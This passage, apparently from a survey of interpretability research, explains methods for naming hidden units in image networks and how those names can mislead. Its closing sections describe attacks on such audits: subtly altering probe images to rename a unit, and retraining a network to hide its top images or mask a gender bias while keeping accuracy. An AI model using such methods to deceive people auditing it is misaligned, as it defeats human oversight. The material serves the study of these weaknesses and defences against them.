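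The two methods often give hidden units different names. Bykov and colleagues applied both to the last group of convolutional layers in a scene-trained ResNet-18. The labels with the best AUC had a mean IoU of 0.006, compared with 0.058 for the labels with the best IoU. In an earlier layer, one unit's best label was "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC, although "ocean" had an IoU of zero. Ocean photographs were among those with the highest average activation. A moderate response across the whole picture would explain this, because it would raise the average without reaching the top 0.5% anywhere.

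AUC also tends to favour narrow concepts. For one ResNet-18 unit, the best label combined recreational vehicle, trailer truck and garbage truck. It had an AUC of 0.96 but applied to only 0.3% of the images. When the researchers required a label to cover at least 1% of the images, INVERT's label became public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. Neither label is wrong, so whoever names the unit has to decide how general the name should be.

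INVERT also tests whether the difference in a unit's response to images with and without the concept could be due to chance. This is useful for rejecting a label proposed beforehand, but less convincing for the label INVERT selects, because INVERT picks the best match from many candidates. The ImageNet vocabulary has 1,473 concepts, including broader categories such as "truck". At the usual significance level of 5%, about 74 of them would pass by chance even for a unit that responded to none of them.

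Several of the same researchers later tested INVERT with *CoSy*, a method that generates new images from each label and measures how well the unit separates them from ordinary photographs. INVERT's labels had a mean AUC of 0.85 to 0.96 on five networks but only 0.73 on a sixth, a vision transformer trained without labels. The test may favour INVERT, which also uses AUC to choose its labels.

Image-level labels make it fairly easy to add a missing concept. INVERT first named one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues knew that networks trained on ImageNet often respond to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. INVERT then named the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The same unit had one of the three largest weights for the category "carton", so the network was probably using watermarks to recognise cardboard boxes. INVERT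 found the better name only because the researchers already suspected that the unit might respond to watermarks and had made labelled examples.

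## Scoring patches against a word list with image-text models

To add "Chinese text" to INVERT's vocabulary, Bykov and colleagues had to supply 50 labelled images. With an image-text model, adding a concept only takes typing a phrase. Most of these methods use CLIP, which has two parts. One converts an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other does the same for a phrase. Training takes a batch of images with captions and adjusts both parts, so that each image's embedding becomes more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions. The measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine,

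cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A trained image-text model can classify patches without further training. To label a patch as *beak*, *wing* or *foot*, the researcher embeds the patch and the three words, then picks the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the patch's. The researcher doesn't have to crop 480 training patches and can change the vocabulary by editing a text file. However, the quality of the labels is limited by how well the model has learned the images and words in question.

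### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to name units without cropping any patches. Their method compares a unit's response to whole images with CLIP's response to the same images:

1. Embed the N probe images and the M words of the vocabulary with CLIP, and fill a matrix P with their products, P(i, m) = Iᵢ · Tₘ. The column for "beak" then has one number per image, which measures how well the word fits that image.

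2. Run the same images through the network under study and average each unit's activation map. This gives a list qₖ of N numbers for unit k.

3. Compare qₖ with every column of P, using a similarity function.

4. Name the unit after the word with the highest similarity.

For most of their experiments, the researchers used the 20,000 most common English words. Labelling the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 took under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for *Network Dissection*.

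The choice of similarity function matters a great deal. The cosine between qₖ and a column of P works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images on which the unit is hardly active. The best function the researchers found, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images with the highest activation. It first converts each row of P into probabilities,

p(t | xᵢ) = exp(a · P(i, t)) / Σₛ exp(a · P(i, s)),

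where s runs over the whole vocabulary and a is 10. The score of word t is then

S(t) = Σₓ log(1 + m(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t).

Here m(x) is the assumed probability that image x shows what the unit responds to. It falls linearly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the 100th and is 0 for all others. The first term is high if the word fits the top images. The second term, with λ = 1, lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many units in the layer, as a vague word like "photo" might.

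The factor m(x) limits how much a single odd image can lower a word's combined probability. If CLIP gives "beak" a probability of 0.0001 on one of the top images, then without m(x) the combined probability of "beak" would be multiplied by 0.0001. With m(x), it is multiplied by about 0.002 if that image ranks first and about 0.03 if it ranks 100th.

### Accuracy on output units

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the category names as the vocabulary. The table shows the share of units that received exactly the right name for each of three sets of probe images. One of these sets, CIFAR-100, is a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of things.

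| Similarity function | ImageNet | Broden | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 57.5% | 36.3% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 47.1% | 23.8% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 70.5% | 46.2% |

Rank reorder rearranges the unit's activations to match the ranking of scores in the word's column and measures how much the list changes. WPMI is like SoftWPMI but gives full weight to a fixed number of top images and ignores the rest.

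The 95% was measured under nearly ideal conditions. Training had pushed each unit towards a single category, the probe images showed those categories, and the right name was always on the list. On a scene-trained ResNet-18, with both methods using Broden's images and labels, CLIP-Dissect named 58.1% of 267 output units correctly, against 43.8% for *Network Dissection*, although only *Network Dissection* used the human annotations.

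The CIFAR-100 result is surprising because the dataset contains no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. This result is a partial exception to the rule that a unit can't be named after something missing from the probe images. A heron unit responds slightly more to some dolphin photographs than to others, and their similarity to the word "heron" apparently varies in much the same way.

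Hidden units have no official names to check labels against, so two evaluators looked at 500 randomly chosen units and judged whether each label matched its unit's ten top images. With "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the overall average was 0.655, and layer averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.82. In a larger study, online workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for words picked at random. A middling rating is therefore weak evidence that a label fits.

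### FALCON: captions for the regions that respond

CLIP-Dissect does not use the position of a unit's response, even when the unit responds to only a small part of the image, such as a bird's beak. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) describes FALCON, which takes the images on which a unit's activation exceeds a threshold and crops each one around the peak of a Grad-CAM heat map. CLIP then finds the five captions in LAION-400M that best match each crop. The candidate names are the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those captions, so the vocabulary is very large but still limited to words people have used in image captions.

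Each word w receives the score

W(w) = (1/n) Σ_q maxₚ C(q, p, w),

where n is the number of crops. C(q, p, w) is the similarity between crop q and its p-th caption if that caption contains w, and 0 if it does not. Suppose there are four crops, and "dog" appears in captions for three of them, with best similarities of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.28. Its score is 0.90/4 ≈ 0.23. A word therefore scores well by appearing in the captions of many crops, even if it describes only their background.

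One unit responded to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. Its highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The two highest-scoring words are the least informative because they fit many other breeds.

FALCON removes such words by finding similar images that leave the unit mostly inactive and deleting words that appear in their captions. An image qualifies if the unit's activation is below its average while the rest of the layer responds much as it does to the top images. To check the second condition, FALCON scales the layer's activations to length 1, leaves out the unit and takes the dot product with the average for the top images. The result must be at least 0.7. For the komondor unit, the captions of these images contained "dog" and "white", so FALCON deleted both words and kept the other four.

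In a test on 115 units, online workers chose FALCON's words as the best description 86.4% of the time. They chose those of MILAN, a model that writes free-form descriptions, 13.5% of the time and those of *Network Dissection* 0.1% of the time. The task favoured FALCON, however, because workers had to choose the words that fitted the top images but not the weakly activating ones, and only FALCON had used the weakly activating images to choose its words. FALCON also leaves most units unnamed, since only about a fifth meet its criteria.

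Deleting a word can remove a correct part of a unit's description. If a unit responds to shaggy white coats but not to shaggy brown ones, "white" belongs in its description. FALCON would still delete the word if the weakly activating images showed smooth-haired white dogs. Bouanani and colleagues make the same general objection, that a concept can be partly relevant and a rule that either keeps or removes it can't represent that.

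### SemanticLens: one embedding per unit

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do without captions. They trace the unit's activation back to the pixels of its top images and crop away the areas whose contribution is less than 1% of the highest. For vision transformers, where their tracing method was not available, they use an enlarged activation map. They then embed the crops with an image-text model and average the results:

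ϑ = (1/n) Σ φ(x),

where φ(x) is the embedding of crop x. In their ImageNet experiments, the average settled down with about 30 crops. Each label t gets the score

s(t) = cos(ϑ, φ(t)) − cos(ϑ, φ(empty text)).

The unit gets the label with the highest score, or no label if none fits better than an empty text. Subtracting the empty text's score corrects for similarity unrelated to the label's meaning.

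Averaging reduces the influence of varied backgrounds. If 30 crops have unrelated backgrounds, the background part of the average shrinks to about 1/√30, or 18%, of its size in a single crop. The part that the crops share keeps its full size.

Because every unit becomes a single vector, a researcher can also search a network by typing in a word. Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 for "watermark" and found units that respond to text printed over photographs. They also inspected some units that mattered for the category "ox" but matched nothing in the vocabulary. These units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which are all common in ImageNet's photographs of oxen.

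The researchers also examined a VGG-16 that detects melanoma, using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. They found units for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin, none of which should affect a diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer because their labels matched such distractions. But when they tinted test images red, the pruned network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Either some units that respond to red skin had not been labelled as such, or units with other labels also carried that information. Retraining the network on images with added distractions worked much better.

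### Why a carton unit can be called "cat"

Averaging removes only what varies from one top image to the next. If a unit responds to cartons and most of its top images show a cat in one, the cat remains in the average.

Bouanani and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. The embedding of a top image is

φ(x⁺) = αc + βf + noise,

where c is the direction for "carton" and f the direction for "cat". For illustration, let both have length 1 and be perpendicular, and let the cat take up more of the picture, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.8. Without the noise, "carton" scores 0.6 and "cat" scores 0.8, so the unit gets the name "cat". More images of the same kind would not change the result. Cropping doesn't help much either, since the cat is inside the carton.

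Contrastive Semantic Projection, their extension of SemanticLens, uses the same idea as FALCON but subtracts directions instead of deleting words:

1. For each top image x⁺, find a look-alike x⁻. This is the image whose CLIP embedding is most similar to that of x⁺ among all images that activate the unit less than its average. For a cat in a carton, it might be a cat on a sofa.

2. Remove part of what the two images share. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, calculate

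   v = φ(x⁺) − γ (φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻)) φ(x⁻).

3. Add up the results for all top images, giving more weight to those with higher activation, and choose the label whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum.

The number γ sets how much is subtracted. At γ = 0, the top image's embedding is unchanged, and at γ = 1, its whole component in the direction of the look-alike's embedding is removed.

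In the example, suppose the look-alike shows only a cat, so that φ(x⁻) = f. The dot product is 0.8, and

v = 0.6c + 0.8(1 − γ)f.

"Carton" now wins for any γ above 0.25.

The researchers found a real case in a sparse autoencoder feature whose top images showed spiders in webs. Other methods named the feature "spider" or "garden spider". The look-alikes showed spiders and insects without webs, and the subtraction changed the label to "spider web". The image with the fifth-highest activation supports this label because it shows a web with no spider.

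### The cost of subtracting too much

In practice, two concepts are rarely perpendicular. If c · f = ρ, full subtraction leaves

α(c − ρf),

so the part of "carton" that overlaps with "cat" disappears along with the cat. The more the top image and its look-alike have in common, the more useful information the method removes.

This happened with a feature that responded to elephants. Its look-alikes showed other animals from the same habitat, so the subtraction removed much of the information that an elephant is an animal. The closest label was then "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ at 0.5, the label became "African elephant".

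The method can also misname a unit that responds only when two things appear together. If a unit responds only to cats in cartons, its look-alikes may again be cats elsewhere, and the subtraction again favours "carton". That name would be wrong, because an empty carton would not activate the unit. Testing the unit on empty cartons would show whether it responds to cartons in general or only to cartons with cats in them.

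### Results on convolutional units and autoencoder features

Bouanani and colleagues tested the methods on the 200 units with the highest average activation in each of two convolutional networks and two sparse autoencoders. They used the category names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, as the word list. The table shows the average activation on images generated from a unit's label, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on the probe images. Linear Explanations, introduced in 2024, fits a combination of concepts to a unit's whole range of activations.

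| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Autoencoder, TopK | Autoencoder, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 35.3 | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.2 | 53.2 | 33.4 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0 | 34.6 | 53.7 | 29.2 |
| Projection, γ = 0.5 | 31.2 | 37.4 | 57.3 | 32.3 |
| Projection, γ = 1 | 34.4 | 37.1 | 57.2 | 34.7 |

The projection did better than SemanticLens on all four sets of units. The gain was about 6 or 7 percentage points on three sets but only about 2 on ResNet-101, roughly the size of the standard error. In a paired test over all the units, the improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance.

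The subtraction itself seems to produce most of the gain. On ResNet-50, the score rose steadily as γ increased from 0 to 1. A simpler rule, in effect a gentler version of FALCON's deletion, lowers a label's score by its similarity to the look-alikes. It reached only 29.6%.

These scores favour labels that produce a strong response. Another test measured how well a unit's activations on real photographs correlated with an image-text model's rating of the label. Linear Explanations came first, with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.24 for the projection. The projection uses only 30 top images and their look-alikes, which helps explain why its labels describe the strongest responses better than the full range.

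The researchers also extended the vocabulary with labels from a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text. They gave it nine top images of each unit and asked for three labels. This raised the projection's score on ResNet-50 from 34.4% to 39.1%. When they also gave the model nine look-alikes, the score rose to 41.2%, and 95 of the 200 units received one of the new labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more suitable words, and a smaller part from contrasting the images.

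### Skin lesions

Look-alikes are a greater problem in medical images, which often differ only in small details. For their case study, Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a skin-lesion version of CLIP, using 16 top images and 16 look-alikes per feature. The starting vocabulary contained only eight diagnoses, so they had GPT-5.2 suggest more labels. They chose it because smaller models gave generic answers without medical content.

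The table gives the average correlation between a feature's activation and the rating of its label by another image-text model for dermatology. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03.

| Method | Eight diagnoses | With labels from top images | With labels from top images and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
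| Projection, γ = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Projection, γ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

With only the eight diagnoses, full subtraction did worst of all. The average similarity between top images and look-alikes was 0.96. For a single pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28, or 28% of the original. The remainder may be mostly accidental differences between the two photographs.

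Half-strength subtraction with the largest vocabulary gave the best result, 0.25. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is about one standard error across 64 features, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The best value of γ also differed from the best value for natural images, and there is no established way to choose it in advance.

The individual labels show more clearly how the look-alikes can help. When GPT-5.2 wrote labels from the top images alone, every method named one feature "hair shafts present". When the labels also drew on the look-alikes, the projection and SemanticLens chose "dense scalp hairs". For another feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes the photographic technique. The look-alikes were close-ups of the same kind, and only the projection chose "longitudinal nail streaks".

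### Errors that come from the image-text model

CLIP-Dissect is weak at naming units that respond to low-level patterns. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it named one unit "zebra" that was probably responding to stripes, and another "underwater" that was probably responding to blue. It missed that a third responded to white backgrounds. A filter in that layer covers only 7 by 7 pixels, far too few to show a zebra. The method cannot take this into account because it compares one number per photograph, and photographs with strong stripes often do show zebras. It got several colours right, and people who described the same units also wrote "underwater" for the blue one.

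Cropping would probably not solve the problem in such early layers. A patch 7 pixels wide, enlarged to CLIP's input size, is a blur unlike the captioned photographs CLIP was trained on. People also rarely mention stripes or background colours when they caption a photograph of an animal. *CoSy*, which tested labels using generated images, also found that they were generally less accurate for lower layers.

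Methods that always pick the closest word also make errors by naming units that have no clear meaning. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to a network that other researchers had trained on about 200 hours of video. The video was recorded from one child's point of view between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and included what adults said to the child. Ke and colleagues used a list of 30,427 words and photographs of 200 kinds of objects. They found units named after objects that the adults had never mentioned, such as rugs, but also units whose labels had no visible connection to their top images.

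The units' labels included slightly less than half of the 200 object names. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the network's convolutional weights with random numbers, and the labels still included about 28% of the names. A random filter responds more to some colours and shapes than to others, and with thousands of words available, one will often fit its top images by chance. An object name on a unit is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise the object.

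Ke and colleagues then tested the names more directly. For each object name, they took the unit that matched it best and showed the network four photographs, one of which showed that object. The unit's activation was highest on the correct photograph in 77.8% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. This supports many of the names, although the researchers had also used the same photograph collection to choose the labels.

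The hardest errors to fix involve differences that the image-text model does not encode. Oikarinen and Weng expect problems with specialised images, such as astronomical ones. Suppose a unit separates two types of galaxy that have the same CLIP embedding. Any method that scores labels with CLIP will then give each label the same score for both types. Contrastive subtraction would make the problem worse, because the nearest look-alike of one type would be a galaxy of the other. With φ(x⁻) = φ(x⁺), the formula gives (1 − γ)φ(x⁺), which is zero at full strength (γ = 1).

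A better image-text model can replace CLIP in these methods without other changes. Dreyer and colleagues found that newer and more capable versions of CLIP more closely matched human judgements of which units have similar top images. Both their group and Bouanani's could use models already trained on medical images to study skin lesions, but someone studying galaxies would first have to collect enough captioned pictures to train a model.

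## Why a name that fits the top patches can mislead

Most of these methods name a unit from the images that activate it most, and people who check the name usually look at the same images. The name can fit all of them and still describe the unit's other responses badly. To measure how poor the description can be, Gale and colleagues ran the 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and recorded the responses of about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers.

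### The Monarch butterfly unit

One unit in the sixth layer looked like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies. Units in this layer give one value for the whole image, so their top patches are whole photographs. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs. Its top-patch precision was 98%, and Zhou and colleagues required 75% to call a unit a detector.

But the set contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs. With a threshold just below the 60th-highest activation, the unit fired on only 59 of them, or 5%. Activations for the other Monarchs were spread across the whole range below the threshold, and 72 did not activate the unit at all.

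With a lower threshold, the unit would respond to more Monarchs, but only 0.17% of the photographs show one. If it also fired on 10% of the other photographs, it would make about 72,000 false responses and at most 1,241 correct ones, so at least 98% of its responses would be false.

Some of the false responses could come from other butterflies, which would make "butterfly" a better name. But other butterflies can't explain most of the false responses, because ImageNet has only five other butterfly categories, with at most 1,300 training photographs each, or 6,500 in total.

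No hidden unit did much better. The one that best ranked its own category above all others was another Monarch unit, in the seventh layer. It had a precision of 97%, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did.

Average activations can be just as misleading. A common measure compares a unit's mean activation on one category, μ₁, with its mean on everything else, μ₀:

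(μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀).

In the seventh layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 for some category. One unit in that layer scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among its top images was orangutans. The measure is high whenever a unit is inactive on most images, because μ₀ is then close to zero.

### High informedness with a high false share

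Gale and colleagues also looked for the best compromise between missing Monarchs and firing on other things. For each unit, they chose the category and threshold with the highest informedness, which is

hit rate + specificity − 1.

Specificity is the share of concept-free images on which the unit does not fire. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires equally often on images with and without the concept. The Monarch unit in the sixth layer had an informedness of 0.82.

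A unit can have high informedness even though nearly all of its responses are false, because informedness gives equal weight to the photographs inside and outside a category, however many there are of each. An average category in this set has about 720 photographs. Suppose a unit fires on all of them and on 11% of the rest. Its informedness is 0.89, yet about 99% of its roughly 80,000 responses are false.

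Gale and colleagues report a false share above 99% for the Monarch unit too, but their other figures imply slightly less. The unit was inactive on 72 Monarch photographs, so its hit rate is at most 94%. With an informedness of 0.82, it can then fire on at most 12% of the other photographs, which gives a false share of at most 98.7%. The discrepancy does not affect their argument. They also call the false share the false-alarm rate, a term that usually means the share of other photographs on which the unit fires, here at most 12%.

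The unit does carry information about Monarchs. When it fires, the chance that the photograph shows one rises from 0.17% to at least 1.3%. This could help a network that combines thousands of units, but it is far from what most readers would understand by "Monarch detector".

### Units that Network Dissection had named "bus"

The researchers then tested 49 units that *Network Dissection* had named "bus". The units came from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. The test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. The table shows how many of the 100 images that activated a unit most strongly were of buses.

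| Network | Units named "bus" | Buses in top 100, unit with highest IoU | Buses in top 100, best unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 7 | 45 and 53 (tie) | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 17 | 27 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects | 25 | 0 | 58 |

None of the 49 units came near a precision of 75%. For 20 of them, even the four example pictures on the *Network Dissection* website showed no bus.

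The names are still much better than chance, since a random set of 100 photographs would include a bus only about one time in four. Unit 191, one of the two tied VGG-16 units, had an average activation of 132 on photographs of buses and 16 on other photographs.

The two tests also measure different things. *Network Dissection* compares regions and accepts an IoU of only 0.04, while ImageNet gives each photograph a single category. If a photograph labelled "traffic light" also shows a bus, a response to the bus counts as a false positive. A unit can therefore score better on regions than on whole images, though this hardly explains a unit with no buses in its top 100.

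### The airplane unit and the removal of units

In the same year, Bau and colleagues published experiments that support a more favourable view. Their airplane unit, which had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, came from a VGG-16 trained only on scenes, such as runways and hangars, with no label for airplanes. They tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training.

Balanced accuracy is the average of hit rate and specificity, so informedness is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The airplane unit, which Bau and colleagues present as a success, therefore has an informedness of 0.71, lower than the 0.82 of the Monarch unit, which Gale and colleagues consider a poor detector. The two groups reach opposite conclusions largely because Gale's group counts false responses in a realistic mix of images, while Bau's gives airplanes and everything else equal weight. The airplane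 result is more impressive in another way, because AlexNet had already learned from the labelled Monarch photographs used to test its unit.

Bau and colleagues removed units to test whether the network uses them. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for a scene category on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on new images.

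| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. Other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing a category's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

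Each of these results supports a different claim about a unit's name:

- The 59 Monarchs support the claim that the top patches show the concept.
- The airplane test supports part of the claim that the unit fires on the concept in general and on little else. The unit fires much more often on airplanes than on other things, but most of its responses would still be false.
- The ski-resort experiment supports the claim that the network uses the units, though the researchers chose them by their effect and not by their names.

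Bau and colleagues tested the link between names and effects more directly in a network that generates pictures of churches. They set the 20 units that best matched "tree" to zero. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Forcing 20 "door" units to high values added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. The names therefore predicted the units' effects, at least for groups of 20 in a network that generates images instead of classifying them.

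### What happens below the top images

A unit's strongest responses also account for little of its effect on the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* set each unit in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn, measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 photographs, and calculated how much of the unit's total effect came from the images that activated it most. The top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of it, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top 10% for 31%. Each top image has about eight times the effect of an average one, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total.

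A name based on a unit's top patches can miss what the unit responds to at lower activations. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top images would suggest the name "skiing", which leaves out the dogs. Sometimes the weaker responses are to the same kind of thing, as in a unit that responded to birds throughout its activation range, with different kinds of bird at different levels.

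### Units with several unrelated meanings

Units that respond to several unrelated things, such as the wheel unit that also responds to cows' legs, are called polysemantic. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes another that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that noise and some common training settings, as well as a shortage of units, can produce polysemantic units.

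A polysemantic unit can easily pass a test of top-patch precision. If 46 of its 60 top images show apples and the other 14 show sports, the name "apple" has a precision of 77%, and a method that allows only one name per unit will label it an apple unit.

Sorting the top images into groups can reveal a unit's other meanings. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes a unit whose top 100 images showed apples, sports and, in three cases, a net-like pattern. The researchers grouped the images by the activations they produced, using k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups around k centres. They found two groups and calculated a direction (a weighted combination of units) for each. Each direction responded to only one of the unit's mixed concepts.

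The groups depend on how a method compares images. *PURE* (2024) groups images by what contributed to the unit's response inside the network, then treats each group as a separate "virtual" unit. For one unit, this comparison made photographs of lacewings, a kind of insect, so similar that the groups no longer matched those based on CLIP embeddings. *DUNE* (2026) groups single positions in the activation map instead of whole images, so positions from one photograph can end up in different groups. This makes sense if the unit responds to both a dog and a violin in the same picture.

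All three methods start from a unit's strongest responses, so they can miss a meaning that appears only at lower activations, like the dogs in the skiing unit. Including more responses helps, but the added ones are weaker and may fit no group.

### Names that change with the probe images

The choice of probe images also affects whether a second meaning appears among the top images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran *Network Dissection* twice on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, once with 19,733 photographs from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both parts of the Broden dataset. In the last layer before the output, 123 units received a name in both runs. The two names were very different for 60 of these units according to the main text, or 69 according to the supplement.

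One unit was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.069, and "horse" on Pascal, with an IoU of 0.171. Another changed from "tent" to "bus". The count of 69 also includes less dramatic changes, such as "car" to "bus" and "field" to "sheep".

When a unit gets different names from two image collections, it may respond to both things, and each collection may show one of them more often. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this explanation and largely rejected it, because only seven of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both names. But their check can easily miss a second meaning. ADE20k uses the label "autobus", and the IoU for "bus" on ADE20k was zero for all the units named "bus" on Pascal. A concept that is very rare in one collection also can't reach 0.04 there.

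They recommend probe images similar to the network's training images. To measure the similarity, they retrained the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the network's original answers. The retrained layer did so for 75.7% of the ADE20k photographs and 63.7% of the Pascal ones, so ADE20k is the better choice for this network, though an imperfect one.

A unit's name can change even when all the images come from the same collection. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) made 100 probe sets by picking images at random from one collection, with repeats allowed. They named each unit once with each set and recorded how often its most common name came up.

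| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

*Network Dissection* needed an average of seven names per unit to cover 90% of the runs on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, compared with 1.3 on the vision transformer. Some changes may matter little because the names are close in meaning. For example, CLIP-Dissect named one unit "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" as the number of probe images varied between 100 and 50,000.

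Yan and colleagues also calculated how many probe images a reliable choice requires. If a method compares names by AUC, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured AUC of every name is within

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n))

of its true value, where M is the number of names, n the number of images and ρ the share of images that show the concept. With 1,000 names, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.08 for concepts in 10% of images, 0.23 for concepts in 1%, and 0.73 for concepts in 0.1%. The last margin is useless, since guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. This is a worst-case limit and typical errors are smaller, but it shows why names for rare things need many more images.

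A name can stay the same under resampling and still be wrong, because every new set comes from the same collection. If nearly all the cartons in that collection contain cats, the name "cat" could win all 100 times.

### Altered probe images

Small changes to the images can also change a name. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise that people can hardly see, with a standard deviation of 2% of the pixel range. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16, this changed 6% of the names from *Network Dissection* and 29% of the descriptions from MILAN. With 5% noise, the figures rose to 18% and 42%. These counts include minor changes, such as "plants" becoming "green grass".

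Deliberate changes are far more effective. To rename a unit from "bus" to "bed", the researchers adjusted the pixels of each chosen image to minimise

A(bus) − A(bed),

where A(c) is the unit's average activation over the pixels that show concept c. No pixel could change by more than a small amount ε. They tried this on unit 191 of the VGG-16, apparently the same "bus" unit that Gale and colleagues had tested. Altering 4% of the 63,296 probe images, by at most 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, was enough to change its name to "bed". The new name even had an IoU of 0.17, which *Network Dissection* would normally treat as a good match.

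Changing fewer than 10% of the images by up to 4 steps renamed 96% of the tested units in that layer when any new name counted. Giving units a particular name was harder and worked for 57%, with changes of up to 6 steps. Names for colours and textures were harder to change than names for objects.

The network stayed the same, so unit 191 responded to ordinary buses and beds as before. The risk arises when someone else supplies the probe images. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an auditor who looks for units that respond to skin colour but relies on images from the company under audit. An auditor who collected the images independently would avoid this attack.

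### Altered networks

Independent images don't help if the company has altered the network. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to keep its answers the same while pushing the activations of all 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer towards zero on each unit's ten top images. In the units they displayed, other images, often of different subjects, replaced nearly all of the top ones. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

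A second version of the attack was meant to make 100 photographs of goldfish the top images for every unit in the layer. Afterwards, the top ten for many units included several goldfish photographs or consisted entirely of them. But the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the units' old and new image rankings was 0.65, which means that about 83% of image pairs kept their order. Because the attack mainly changed the top of the ranking, a test of hit rates on many labelled images would have a good chance of revealing it.

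A third attack hid a bias. AlexNet's recognition rate for baseball players was 77 percentage points higher for one gender than for the other. Nanfack and colleagues retrained it so that 200 units related to people responded similarly to both genders. The top images of these units became more balanced, but the gap in recognition was still 73 points.

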